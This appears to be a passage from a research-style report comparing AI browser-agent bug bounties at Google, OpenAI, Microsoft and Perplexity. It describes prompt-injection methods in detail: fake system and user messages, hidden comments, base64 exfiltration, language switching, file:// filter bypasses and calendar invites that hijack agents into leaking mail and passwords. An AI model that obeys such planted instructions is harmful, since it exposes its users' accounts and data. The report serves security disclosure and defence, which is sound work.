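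The flaw also fits the traditional bounty process because a triager can reproduce it with a test extension and Google can fix it in a Chrome update. If Google stops an injection by retraining Gemini on its own servers, there may be no Chrome update to attach a CVE to. Public CVE lists will therefore probably include more flaws like the one in the panel than successful attacks on the planner.

The March 2025 rules would have lowered the reward because the attack requires the user to install an extension, and they pay the full amount only for flaws that an attacker can trigger from the web without one. The reduction makes sense when users are unlikely to install what the attack needs, but it may undervalue this attack, because many people install extensions and these permissions would not have triggered a warning.

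### Google's separate programme for AI products

Two months before the Chrome offer, Google launched another bounty, the AI VRP, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced on 6 October in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. It took over AI issues from Google's Abuse VRP, which rewards reports of ways to misuse its products, and combined the rewards for abuse and security flaws. Google employees Parsons and Bennett admit in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" before the change.

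Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that an issue belongs in the AI VRP if interaction with a language model or another generative AI system is an integral part of it. The takeover of the Gemini panel would probably not qualify, since the extension needed no response from the model.

The programme has eight categories. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, they include attacks that:

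- change a victim's account or data
- leak sensitive information without the user's approval
- steal a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model
- persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment
- use server features without authorisation
- cause a lasting denial of service
- place convincing phishing content on Google's own sites.

The reward also depends on the product. Google puts Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive, in a flagship tier. The standard tier includes AI Studio, where developers try out Gemini models, and the coding agent Jules. A third tier covers other AI integrations in Google products, with some exceptions.

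| Result of the attack | Flagship | Standard | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the victim's account or data | $20,000 | $15,000 | not reported |
| Leak of sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

These are the maximum base rewards. Bonuses for a well-written report or a novel attack can raise the top payment to $30,000, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that Google uses the same multipliers in its other programmes. Parker mentions only "up to $20,000" for Chrome's agent, so it is unclear whether reports about the agent can also earn the bonuses. Less serious AI issues earn much less. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives a maximum of $5,000 for stealing a model or enabling phishing.

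News reports seem to disagree about whether the programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks, while TechRadar lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. The likely explanation is that Google excludes injections that only change what a model writes and pays for those that lead to one of the listed harms. An email that makes Gemini give a rude summary would belong in product feedback, but one that makes it delete the user's files could qualify as an attack on the account. Google takes a similar approach with Chrome's agent.

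The boundary between the two programmes is less clear. Chromium directs reports of injections that make Chrome's AI features act harmfully or leak information to Chrome's security tracker. The FAQ still directs reports of prompts that give access to Google's servers, or reveal the standing instructions that Google gives the model, to the Abuse VRP and the general Google VRP, but some of these presumably belong in the AI VRP since the October change.

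If hidden instructions in an email make Gemini leak other messages from inside Gmail, the flaw is in a flagship product and seems to belong to the AI VRP. If Chrome's agent opens the same email in a tab and forwards the messages, Chromium's instructions point to the Chrome programme. The weakness in the model could be the same in both cases, so a researcher might plausibly report a single discovery to either programme. Google has not made clear whether the AI features in Chrome are among the exceptions to the AI VRP's third tier.

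The payments so far suggest that Google usually pays less than the maximum for work on AI flaws. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026) puts the AI VRP's payments at $350,000 and Google's total for AI reports at $890,000. At an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, before either offer, Google received more than 70 reports on AI products and awarded over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report. The Chrome programme paid $3.7 million in 2025, but that covers all kinds of browser bugs, and the agent offer was open for only the last three weeks of the year.

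## OpenAI's and Microsoft's separate bounties for AI products

OpenAI and Microsoft each run a separate bounty for AI products, as Google does, but they divide reports differently. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for harmful behaviour that may not count as a security vulnerability. Microsoft handles reports of flaws in its Edge browser's AI features through the bounty for its Copilot assistant, and pays for them mostly under traditional software security categories.

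### Why OpenAI opened a second bounty

OpenAI has run a security bounty on Bugcrowd, a platform similar to HackerOne, since April 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI had rewarded 409 flaws by March 2026. In its rules as of November 2025, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that a developer can fix directly. It directed such reports to an unpaid feedback form. A model's output could earn a reward only if it also had a verifiable effect on the security of a product in scope.

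Under those rules, a triager could reasonably classify agent hijacking as either a security flaw or a weakness of the model. The new bounty accepts serious safety and abuse risks that don't meet the criteria for a vulnerability, so researchers no longer have to convince the triager that hijacking is a security flaw to be paid.

OpenAI hasn't entirely given up its older view, though. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes programme rules that require a report to concern a design or implementation issue with clear steps to fix it. OpenAI says it cannot reward "requests for general product improvements". A report that only shows the agent following hidden text may therefore fail, because nobody has a complete fix for that. A report is more likely to succeed if it also identifies something specific to change, such as the agent sending an email without asking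 the user.

### What the safety bounty covers

The announcement lists three kinds of agent behaviour:

- Text from an attacker reliably hijacks a victim's agent, which then does something harmful or leaks sensitive information.
- An OpenAI agent does something disallowed on OpenAI's own website at scale.
- An OpenAI agent does something else that could be harmful, and the researcher can show that the harm is plausible and material.

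According to ITPro, the rules require that an attacker could abuse the issue. The last item is broad enough to include an agent that deletes the wrong files after an ordinary request, but that mistake may not qualify if no attacker can trigger it. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions such as bans. These two categories mainly protect the company.

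OpenAI wants researchers to use the security bounty for flaws that give someone access to features or data beyond their permissions. The teams behind both bounties assess the reports and can move them between programmes. If a website could send commands to the agent as if the user had typed them, as in Koi's attack on Claude's extension, the report would probably go to the security bounty. A report about an agent following instructions in a hidden comment would go to the safety bounty.

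Researchers could report many attacks to either program. If somebody repeated Chaikin and Sahib's attack on Comet against a ChatGPT user, the report would describe both a hijacked agent and an account takeover made possible by the stolen login code.

The difference could greatly affect the reward. OpenAI's announcement of the safety bounty gives no amounts, but SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues that come with clear recommendations for fixing them. That was similar to the security bounty, which listed $200 to $6,500 per flaw in November 2025. OpenAI raised the security rewards on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) gives a new base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour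 découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* repeats an illustrative example in which the reward for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses.

Neither article mentions an increase in the safety bounty. If its maximum is still $7,500, a researcher with an attack like the one on Comet would do better to report it as an account takeover, though the triagers may not agree with that classification.

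Typical rewards are probably much smaller than these maximums. A few days after the safety bounty opened, the news site DIGIT found two rewards on its Bugcrowd page, averaging $500. Two payments are too few to establish a pattern, but the security bounty's rewards also averaged only $590.95 over the previous three months.

Like most other agent bounties, OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company pays for some of them separately. In July 2026, it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak of its models' biological safeguards to $50,000, more than six times the reported maximum for hijacking an agent. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* adds that researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The reward is presumably high because of the possible consequences of biological misuse, and restricting entry makes sense because participants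 try to extract dangerous information.

### The 50% rule

OpenAI counts a behaviour as a hijacking only if it is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". Google sets no such minimum for Chrome's agent. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many attempts a researcher has to make, or whether its own attempts count instead.

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction on a test page and gives the agent the same task ten times. The agent leaks the contents of a test mailbox in five of the ten runs. The observed rate is 50%, but the true rate, meaning the share of successes over a very large number of runs, may be quite different. A common way to estimate the range is the 95% Wilson interval:

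(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 10, the interval runs from about 24% to 76%, so the researcher's result is compatible with an attack that works anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the time. With 50 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%.

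A ten-run test will therefore often produce the wrong result. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times and appearing to qualify, while one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of falling short. A researcher can also repeat the test and submit only the best result. Over five batches of ten runs, the 30% attack has about a 56% chance of passing at least once. OpenAI can guard against this by running the attack itself, but if it also uses ten runs, its result will be just as uncertain. These figures assume that each run is independent and that the model doesn't change in the meantime. OpenAI's retraining can easily make the second assumption false.

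More seriously, the threshold excludes attacks that are well worth a criminal's time. If 10,000 agents read a comment that works 5% of the time, the attacker gets into about 500 mailboxes. The attacker can also target the same person repeatedly. If each malicious email has an independent 5% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance that at least one of 14 succeeds is about 51%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't define an attempt, so a researcher might be able to submit the 14 emails as a single attack that meets the threshold.

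Anthropic's published success rates are averages over many attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 50% threshold, which applies to each attack. An average of 1.4% could mean that all the attacks work occasionally, or that one in 70 works every time and the rest never do. Of these attacks, OpenAI would pay only for the one that works every time.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 50%, but a high threshold keeps out reports based on one lucky run and makes a fix much easier to check. If an attack works half the time and the fix does nothing, ten attempts in a row will all fail only about once in a thousand. If the attack works 5% of the time, all ten will fail about 60% of the time, and an engineer would need 59 consecutive failures to bring that chance below 5%. Each run may involve an agent working through many pages, so checking the fix for one report could take a lot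 of time.

The rule is a defensible way to limit the triage team's work, but it is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI could accept a lower success rate when an attack can reach many people or do lasting harm, and ask the researcher for more runs in return. For example, ten successes in 200 runs would put the true rate between about 3% and 9%. This would be enough to show that the attack is real, with the researcher doing most of the work.

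It is also unclear how the threshold affects the size of the reward. OpenAI reserves its highest safety rewards for "consistently reproducible" issues, in SecurityWeek's wording. An attack that fails half the time might qualify for payment but not count as consistently reproducible.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI looks for hijackings itself rather than depending on outside reports. It released its agentic browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for macOS in October 2025, with an agent mode in preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an AI model that the company had trained to attack that agent.

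The attacking model writes a possible injection, such as an email with hidden instructions, and sends it to a simulator. The simulator predicts how the Atlas agent would behave if it came across the injection during a task, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before producing a final version.

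OpenAI trains the attacking model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to success. The attacker therefore also improves from one attack to the next, unlike the TAP method that Wang and colleagues used. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because the harm it wants to test for, such as a bank transfer, may come only after many steps, so the attacker gets little feedback along the way.

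OpenAI's attacker also has information outsiders lack. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so an outside researcher whose injection fails usually sees only that it failed. The attacker may be able to see whether the agent recognised the email as hostile or never reached the injected instructions.

OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not come up in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In the one example OpenAI gives, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

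OpenAI writes in the same post that its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email. OpenAI doesn't explain why this safeguard didn't stop the resignation. The agent may not have asked for confirmation, or the demonstration may have left that step out. The implications for users would be very different in each case.

OpenAI used the new attacks to train another version of the agent's model, which it had released to all Atlas users by the time of the post. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. It can use the attack records to improve its monitoring and the model's standing instructions, and it plans to use real attacks in the same process.

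The resignation letter shows that the attacker can find a serious attack, but the post contains no attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer the new model is. OpenAI also doesn't say how many new strategies it found. It compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which also persist, and says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. It aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to do whatever their emails require.

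OpenAI told users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that its short-lived Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August 2026. The company has moved the browsing agent to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports that OpenAI's James Sun explained the decision by saying it was much harder to get people to change browsers than to build features for the browser they already used. The Safety Bug Bounty covers browser agents and "similar agentic products", so it should apply to the replacements too.

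### What this leaves for outside researchers

As at Google, researchers who only reword known injections now compete with OpenAI's automated testing. Those with unusual ideas probably still have room to contribute. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker found strategies missing from outside reports, but it doesn't say whether outsiders had found any that its attacker missed. The security firm Zenity also found attacks on Atlas.

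The software around the model is likely to be a better target than the model itself. OpenAI designed the attacker to find text that misleads the agent, and a simulator may not reproduce every connection between the agent and a real browser. One researcher earned $5,000 for reporting a flaw in that connecting code in Atlas. The desktop app and the Chrome extension contain new code of this kind, so researchers have new places to look for flaws even if the model has had months of training against injections.

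OpenAI's November 2026 changes also favour this sort of work. Clubic reports that researchers who find security flaws can now earn a 15% bonus for a reproducible proof. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI will set aside extra money for short campaigns on newly launched features.

Researchers who report hijackings may get less public credit as well. Under its November 2025 policy, OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, such as an app, but not to flaws on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy also excludes problems with model behaviour, so, as at Google, a hijacking that OpenAI fixes by retraining will probably get no CVE. Under the security bounty, OpenAI promises credit to the first person whose report of a unique flaw leads to "a code or configuration change". SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty follows the same rules with some additions, but retraining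 a model isn't clearly a code or configuration change.

Outsiders can still give an independent account of how well the defences work, which internal testing can't, but OpenAI's rules limit when they can publish it. The security bounty requires researchers to keep the details confidential until OpenAI releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. This is normal for a bug that a patch can fix, but it is less clear what should happen after 90 days if the attack still works some of the time.

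### Microsoft's Copilot bounty

Microsoft covers its Copilot assistant on the web, in mobile apps, in Windows and in Edge through the *Copilot Bounty Program*, but has no special category for harmful agents. Since 27 October 2025, the policy has explicitly included Copilot Mode, which builds the assistant and its agent features into the browser. A day later, Microsoft added a note to the rules of its older Edge bounty that sends flaws in Copilot Mode's AI systems to the Copilot programme, so a researcher who hijacks the agent in Edge should report it there.

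The Copilot bounty includes Edge only on Windows, while the Edge bounty also accepts flaws on macOS, Linux, Android and iOS. For the Copilot bounty, researchers must test with a personal account. Microsoft has a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, but it pays only for flaws in the top two severity levels.

The reward in the Copilot programme depends on the type of flaw, its severity and how complete the report is. Some of the maximum amounts are:

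| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Microsoft pays nothing for low-severity flaws. It can go above the listed amounts at its own discretion.

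Prompt injection doesn't have its own row in Microsoft's award table. The closest category is probably inference manipulation, since "inference" is the technical term for a model producing a response. But if hidden text on a page makes Copilot leak the user's email, the result is also information disclosure. Microsoft pays only the highest award for which a report qualifies, so a critical leak could earn the researcher up to $12,000 for information disclosure instead of $8,000 for inference manipulation.

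Microsoft rates severity using two sets of criteria, one for AI systems and one for online services. According to eWeek, in 2025 it rated as moderate a flaw that made it possible to infer whether particular records were in a model's training data. An attack that exposes someone else's mailbox would presumably rate higher.

Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays a tenth of the full amount for an incomplete report of any type of flaw in the table, so the critical leak would earn only $1,200. The Edge bounty pays half for an incomplete report of a serious information leak. A complete Edge report must include a proof of concept that reliably reproduces the flaw. If Microsoft applies a similar standard to Copilot, a hijacking that works half the time could meet OpenAI's threshold but earn only a tenth of the full reward from Microsoft.

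Microsoft asks researchers to type a command into the chat that returns the conversation's ID, and to include the ID in the report. Triagers can then presumably look up what happened in that session, even if the agent behaves differently the next time and the attack is hard to repeat.

A flaw that causes the same kind of harm can also earn more if it doesn't involve AI. The Edge bounty pays up to $20,000 for an information leak rated critical or important, while the Copilot bounty pays $12,000 or $6,000. To earn the Edge reward, however, the researcher has to find a flaw that doesn't exist in Chrome, which shares most of its code with Edge. The Edge rules also exclude experimental features that users turn on with a flag, so a bounty with that rule wouldn't cover Brave's agent.

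Microsoft excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker, which rules out most jailbreaks. It also excludes attempts to reveal Copilot's standing instructions and flaws that need extensive or unlikely actions by the user. That last exclusion should not cover a flaw that only needs the user to click once for a summary.

Microsoft may also refuse to pay for categories of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Read strictly, this could cover nearly all prompt injection, since every vendor is looking for a general defence. Microsoft probably doesn't mean it that way, because it would then have no reason to exclude harmless injections separately. But it could still use the wording to reject almost any prompt injection report.

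Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. This is a problem if one of those models makes Copilot vulnerable to a particular hidden instruction, because OpenAI's safety bounty, according to ITPro, requires an issue in an active OpenAI product. If the attack works in Edge but not in ChatGPT, Microsoft could attribute it to the model and OpenAI could attribute it to Microsoft's product, so the researcher might receive no bounty.

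## Perplexity Comet: a pre-launch audit, a bounty and disputed fixes

A researcher who hijacks the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser has only one company to report to, but Perplexity's responses have varied a lot. It has learned of flaws from auditors it hired, a competitor and researchers who used its bounty. It rated one report critical and marked at least three others "not applicable", then reversed its decision on one of those.

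### The audit before launch

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to attack Comet's assistant before releasing the browser. The audit was under way in April 2025, but Trail of Bits didn't publish the details until February 2026, in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

The auditors began with a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want and how they could get it. They divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's computer, which holds the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which run the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history move data between the two zones, so the auditors looked for ways a web page could misuse them.

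They built five exploits from four techniques:

- **Summarisation instructions:** the page tells the agent how to summarise it, and the agent often complies.
- **Fake security mechanisms:** the page presents a harmful step as part of a CAPTCHA or a "validator".
- **Fake system instructions:** text on the page imitates the format of instructions from Comet's developers.
- **Fake user requests:** text on the page imitates a message from the user.

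Each exploit started when the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, and ended with the user's Gmail messages on the attacker's server. In the simplest one, the attacker wrote that the page's text was split into three fragments, which the agent had to fetch and combine. The address of the first fragment redirected to Gmail. The agent then copied the user's email as if it were part of the article and submitted it to the attacker's site. The instructions didn't have to mention email, so a filter that looks for suspicious requests might have missed them.

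Another exploit used two pages. The first contained a fake message from the user, apologising for choosing the wrong page and authorising the agent to share personal information with the attacker's site. The second page then relied on that permission.

These attacks can be unpredictable. The auditors added a fake system warning that threatened the agent with shutdown, accidentally misspelling several words. The misspelled version worked, but when they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A vendor that tested only the corrected version would have wrongly concluded that Comet could resist this attack.

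Trail of Bits recommended that companies building AI products map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment, and assign separate levels of trust to system instructions, user input and outside content. It also advised them to test regularly against a library of injection techniques, give the agent only the permissions it needs, and validate and monitor its input as they would any other untrusted input. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits doesn't describe the fixes or mention a retest.

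### Brave's report and the incomplete fix

Three months after the audit's tests, Chaikin and Sahib found that asking Comet to summarize a page could still lead it into the user's Gmail. Instructions hidden in their Reddit comment made the agent fetch a one-time login code for the user's Perplexity account. Because the user was already logged in to Perplexity, the instructions first sent the agent to Perplexity's address with an extra dot at the end. The browser treats that address as a different domain, so the existing login did not apply and the agent could reach a login form.

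| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave discovers the flaw and reports it |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the flaw is patched |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| Later | Brave finds that Perplexity has not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reports it again |

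Perplexity made its first fix within two days, but Brave found a day later that it was incomplete. The clean result on 13 August also turned out to be misleading. Brave published 26 days after reporting the vulnerability, much sooner than Chrome, which normally allows 14 weeks between a fix and publication.

Perplexity's head of communications said that the flaw was fixed, that the company had worked directly with Brave, and that it had "a pretty robust bounty program", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. This may not contradict Brave's later update, since Perplexity could have stopped the exact attack Brave reported while a variant still worked. But users would probably take "fixed" to mean that a comment could no longer hijack their browser.

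### Two findings that Perplexity turned down

On 27 August, a week after Brave's publication, the security firm LayerX reported an attack known as CometJacking. Perplexity allows a link to contain a question for the assistant, so an attacker could write the question and get the victim to click the link, without needing hostile text on a web page. The link could also direct the assistant to the user's stored memory and connected services, such as Gmail and Google Calendar, instead of the web.

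Perplexity had a check to stop the assistant from sending sensitive data to an outside server. LayerX got around it by having the assistant first convert the data to base64, a standard way to write data as letters and digits. In its tests, LayerX used such links to steal email and calendar invitations.

Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". According to CyberInsider's *Comet AI browser vulnerable to full data exfiltration via malicious URLs*, LayerX had filed two reports, one on the injection and another a day later on the data leak, and Perplexity gave both the same answer. The marketing site Valasys Media mentions a later patch but LayerX does not, so it is unclear whether Perplexity fixed the flaw.

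Perplexity may have treated the question in the link as the user's own prompt, much as Chromium treats text that a user pastes in. That would be a poor reason to reject the report, since the attacker wrote the question and the victim only clicked a link. If the demonstrations worked as LayerX describes, one click exposed the victim's mailbox to the attacker, which is clearly a security impact.

Perplexity rejected a report from the security firm ActiveFence in September but later changed its mind. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes how hidden text on a page made the assistant tell users that they had reached their request limit, in a message with an "upgrade" link to a fake payment page. ActiveFence later hid the instructions in a Google Docs document, in a tiny image's alternative text, which screen readers use but most people never see.

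ActiveFence submitted the finding to Perplexity's public bounty on 16 September, and Perplexity marked it "non-applicable" nine days later. On 30 September, ActiveFence asked for permission to publish, and it published on 6 October. Three days later, Perplexity reclassified the report as "Markdown/HTML Injection" and raised its severity. ActiveFence took the post down for four days so Perplexity could work on a fix.

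The first decision is understandable because the attack only displays a link, which the user still has to click, and Chromium would not consider that a new way to attack someone. However, a warning in the assistant's own panel is more convincing than the same warning on an unfamiliar website. The new classification also gave Perplexity a familiar software flaw to fix, since it could restrict which links the assistant displays without solving prompt injection.

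Another, simpler explanation is that a triager may have tested the attack with a paid account and seen it fail. ActiveFence notes in another edition of the post that the attack worked on the free version of Comet but not on the paid Pro version. The researchers suspect that free users get a weaker model, at least after they reach a usage limit. Neither company says that a triager made this mistake, but it would be easy to make when a vendor can change the model without changing the browser.

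### Faint text in a screenshot

Brave reported another flaw in Comet on 1 October 2025. Comet users can ask the assistant about a screenshot of a page. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background. People could hardly see the text, but Comet extracted it and passed it to the model with the user's question.

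A filter that checks only the text in a page's markup would miss this attack, since the instructions are in an image. Brave told Perplexity on 2 October that it planned to publish, and it published on 21 October. Brave's timeline includes no reply or fix from Perplexity.

### What is known about the bounty's terms

Perplexity runs its bounty through Bugcrowd, which OpenAI also uses. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, confirms that Comet has a bounty programme, but the reward table and exact scope are unconfirmed. Researchers have found prompt injections in Comet as well as traditional browser flaws, including the universal XSS flaw that Hacktron describes in *Perplexity Comet UXSS*. Brave, LayerX, ActiveFence and Zenity don't mention any payment in their accounts of prompt injections.

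Without a published scope, a researcher has to guess from Perplexity's earlier decisions whether it will accept a report of a hijacking. Those decisions are confusing, because Perplexity accepted Brave's report of a stolen login code but saw no security impact in LayerX's report of stolen email.

Perplexity and the security firm SquareX also disagreed over whether a report had reached Perplexity properly. SquareX said that a hidden interface in Comet could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims* reports that Perplexity called the claim "entirely false" because an attack would require developer mode, the user's consent and a manually installed extension. SquareX replied that outside researchers had repeated its attack and that Perplexity had quietly updated Comet to disable the interface.

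The companies also disagree about what happened when SquareX reported the vulnerability. In TechPlugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser*, Perplexity says SquareX sent a link to a document Perplexity couldn't open, then didn't answer a request for access. SquareX says Perplexity never responded to its submission. The update suggests Perplexity saw some reason to restrict the interface, but it doesn't show how realistic the attack was.

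### From a calendar invite to local files

In March 2026, Zenity published a group of attacks called PleaseFix. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the first, in which the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation and the victim asks Comet to accept it. Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click anything after making that ordinary request.

The invitation starts with normal meeting details, followed by many blank lines and then the hidden instructions. To let its agent use a page, Comet lists the page's buttons and other controls, each with an identifier. Zenity wrote text that looked like an entry from that list, so the agent treated it as a real button. Zenity also extracted Comet's standing instructions, learned from them how Comet formats the reminders it sends to its own model, and copied that format.

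The fake button sent the agent to a website with further instructions in Hebrew, because Zenity had found that switching languages helped an attack get past Comet's safeguards. A button on the site then redirected the agent to a file:// address, which makes a browser display files on the user's computer. The instructions presented the search for a file of passwords as a treasure hunt. After reading the file, the agent put its contents in an address on the attacker's server and opened it. In one version, Comet warned the user only after the data had left. In another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

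Zenity improved the attack by testing it repeatedly on its own accounts until it worked reliably with many different user requests. A criminal could do the same and then send the real victim just one invitation. Zenity points out that the vendor could notice so much testing.

Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025. A month later, Bugcrowd raised it to P1, the highest level, but Perplexity did not contact Zenity until 4 December. On 23 January 2026, Perplexity introduced a rule that stops the agent, but not the user, from opening file:// addresses.

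Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet* shows that this rule was a security boundary, enforced by checks in the extension that receives commands from Perplexity's servers and carries them out in the browser. Zenity got around it within four days by adding a prefix that tells the browser to show a page's source code. Perplexity began work on a second patch the same day, and Zenity confirmed it on 13 February. Zenity had extended its publication deadline from 90 to 120 days to allow for this work.

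The second patch may not have been enough either. Zenity says in *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an undated overview, that it bypassed the file restriction twice, the second time by adding a suffix to the address. It reported the additional bypasses to Perplexity but doesn't say whether they are fixed. These are ordinary filter mistakes, and Perplexity can fix each one permanently.

### The password vault

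Zenity reported another attack on 3 November 2025, this time to both Perplexity and the password manager 1Password. The two companies had announced a partnership in September, so Comet users had a reason to install 1Password's extension. By default, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website.

In Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* post, the agent again takes its instructions from a calendar invitation. It opens the user's 1Password vault, searches for an entry, reveals the password and sends it to the attacker. In a more serious version, the agent changes the account password and copies the Secret Key, which is also needed to sign in on a new device. The attacker can then take over the account unless it has multi-factor authentication, which would block the final login but would not stop the agent from leaking individual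 passwords.

1Password concluded that this was not a vulnerability in its product, since the agent used a session the user had legitimately opened. It still added settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. Perplexity improved its injection detection, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users block it from chosen sites.

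Blocking 1Password's site would have prevented the whole attack, but the user has to set this up, and 1Password's new settings are also optional. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* reports that Perplexity fixed the browser-side problem before publication. That account fits the file attack better than the 1Password attack, and The Decoder notes that the default configuration remained exposed. A sensible default would keep the agent out of password vaults unless the user specifically allows it.

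### Perplexity's research on detection

Perplexity has also published research on how to recognise injections before they reach the agent. Evoke Security (2025) summarises Perplexity's layered design, which includes asking for confirmation before sensitive actions and telling the user when Comet finds something suspicious. Perplexity then released BrowseSafe, a set of 14,719 web pages for testing detectors. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 38,675 pairs of pages that are the same except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't succeed just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer.

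The researchers, several of whom work at Perplexity, collected most of the injections (32,187) from live websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. In 24.4% of the injection-page pairs, the two share no language, so Zenity's use of Hebrew was less unusual than it might seem.

The researchers trained a small detector that reads a page's text before the agent acts on it. On HTML pages, it wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages, and its accuracy implies that it missed about 2% of the attacks. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model with the best overall score, wrongly flagged 14.3% of the clean pages. The small detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the most advanced models.

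Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. The share of alarms that are real is:

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of pages that contain an injection, R is the share of attacks the detector catches, and F is the share of clean pages it flags. If one page in 1,000 contains an injection, only about 7% of the small detector's alarms on HTML pages are real, and under 1% of GPT-6 Astra's are. The frequency of injections on the pages people visit is unknown, but a detector that blocks every page it flags could easily annoy users. ActiveFence saw Comet refuse to summarise pages with hidden instructions, when it could have ignored the instructions and summarised the rest.

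Detection is still worth doing separately, because a model that can recognise an attack may obey it anyway. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model identified the attack when asked only to look for one.

Their results against a persistent attacker are less encouraging. They tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks, and the original injections succeeded on at most 4% of them. The researchers then gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each task, starting with the original injection and revising it based on the agent's responses. The success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. These agents ran in a sandbox without all of Comet's defences, so the figures don't show how often an attack on Comet would succeed, but they suggest that Zenity's method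 of revising an attack until it works would be easy to automate.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection-based defences usually lower an attack's chance of success without eliminating that class of attack. An agent with a detector therefore still needs limits on what it can do.

### What the audit caught and what came later

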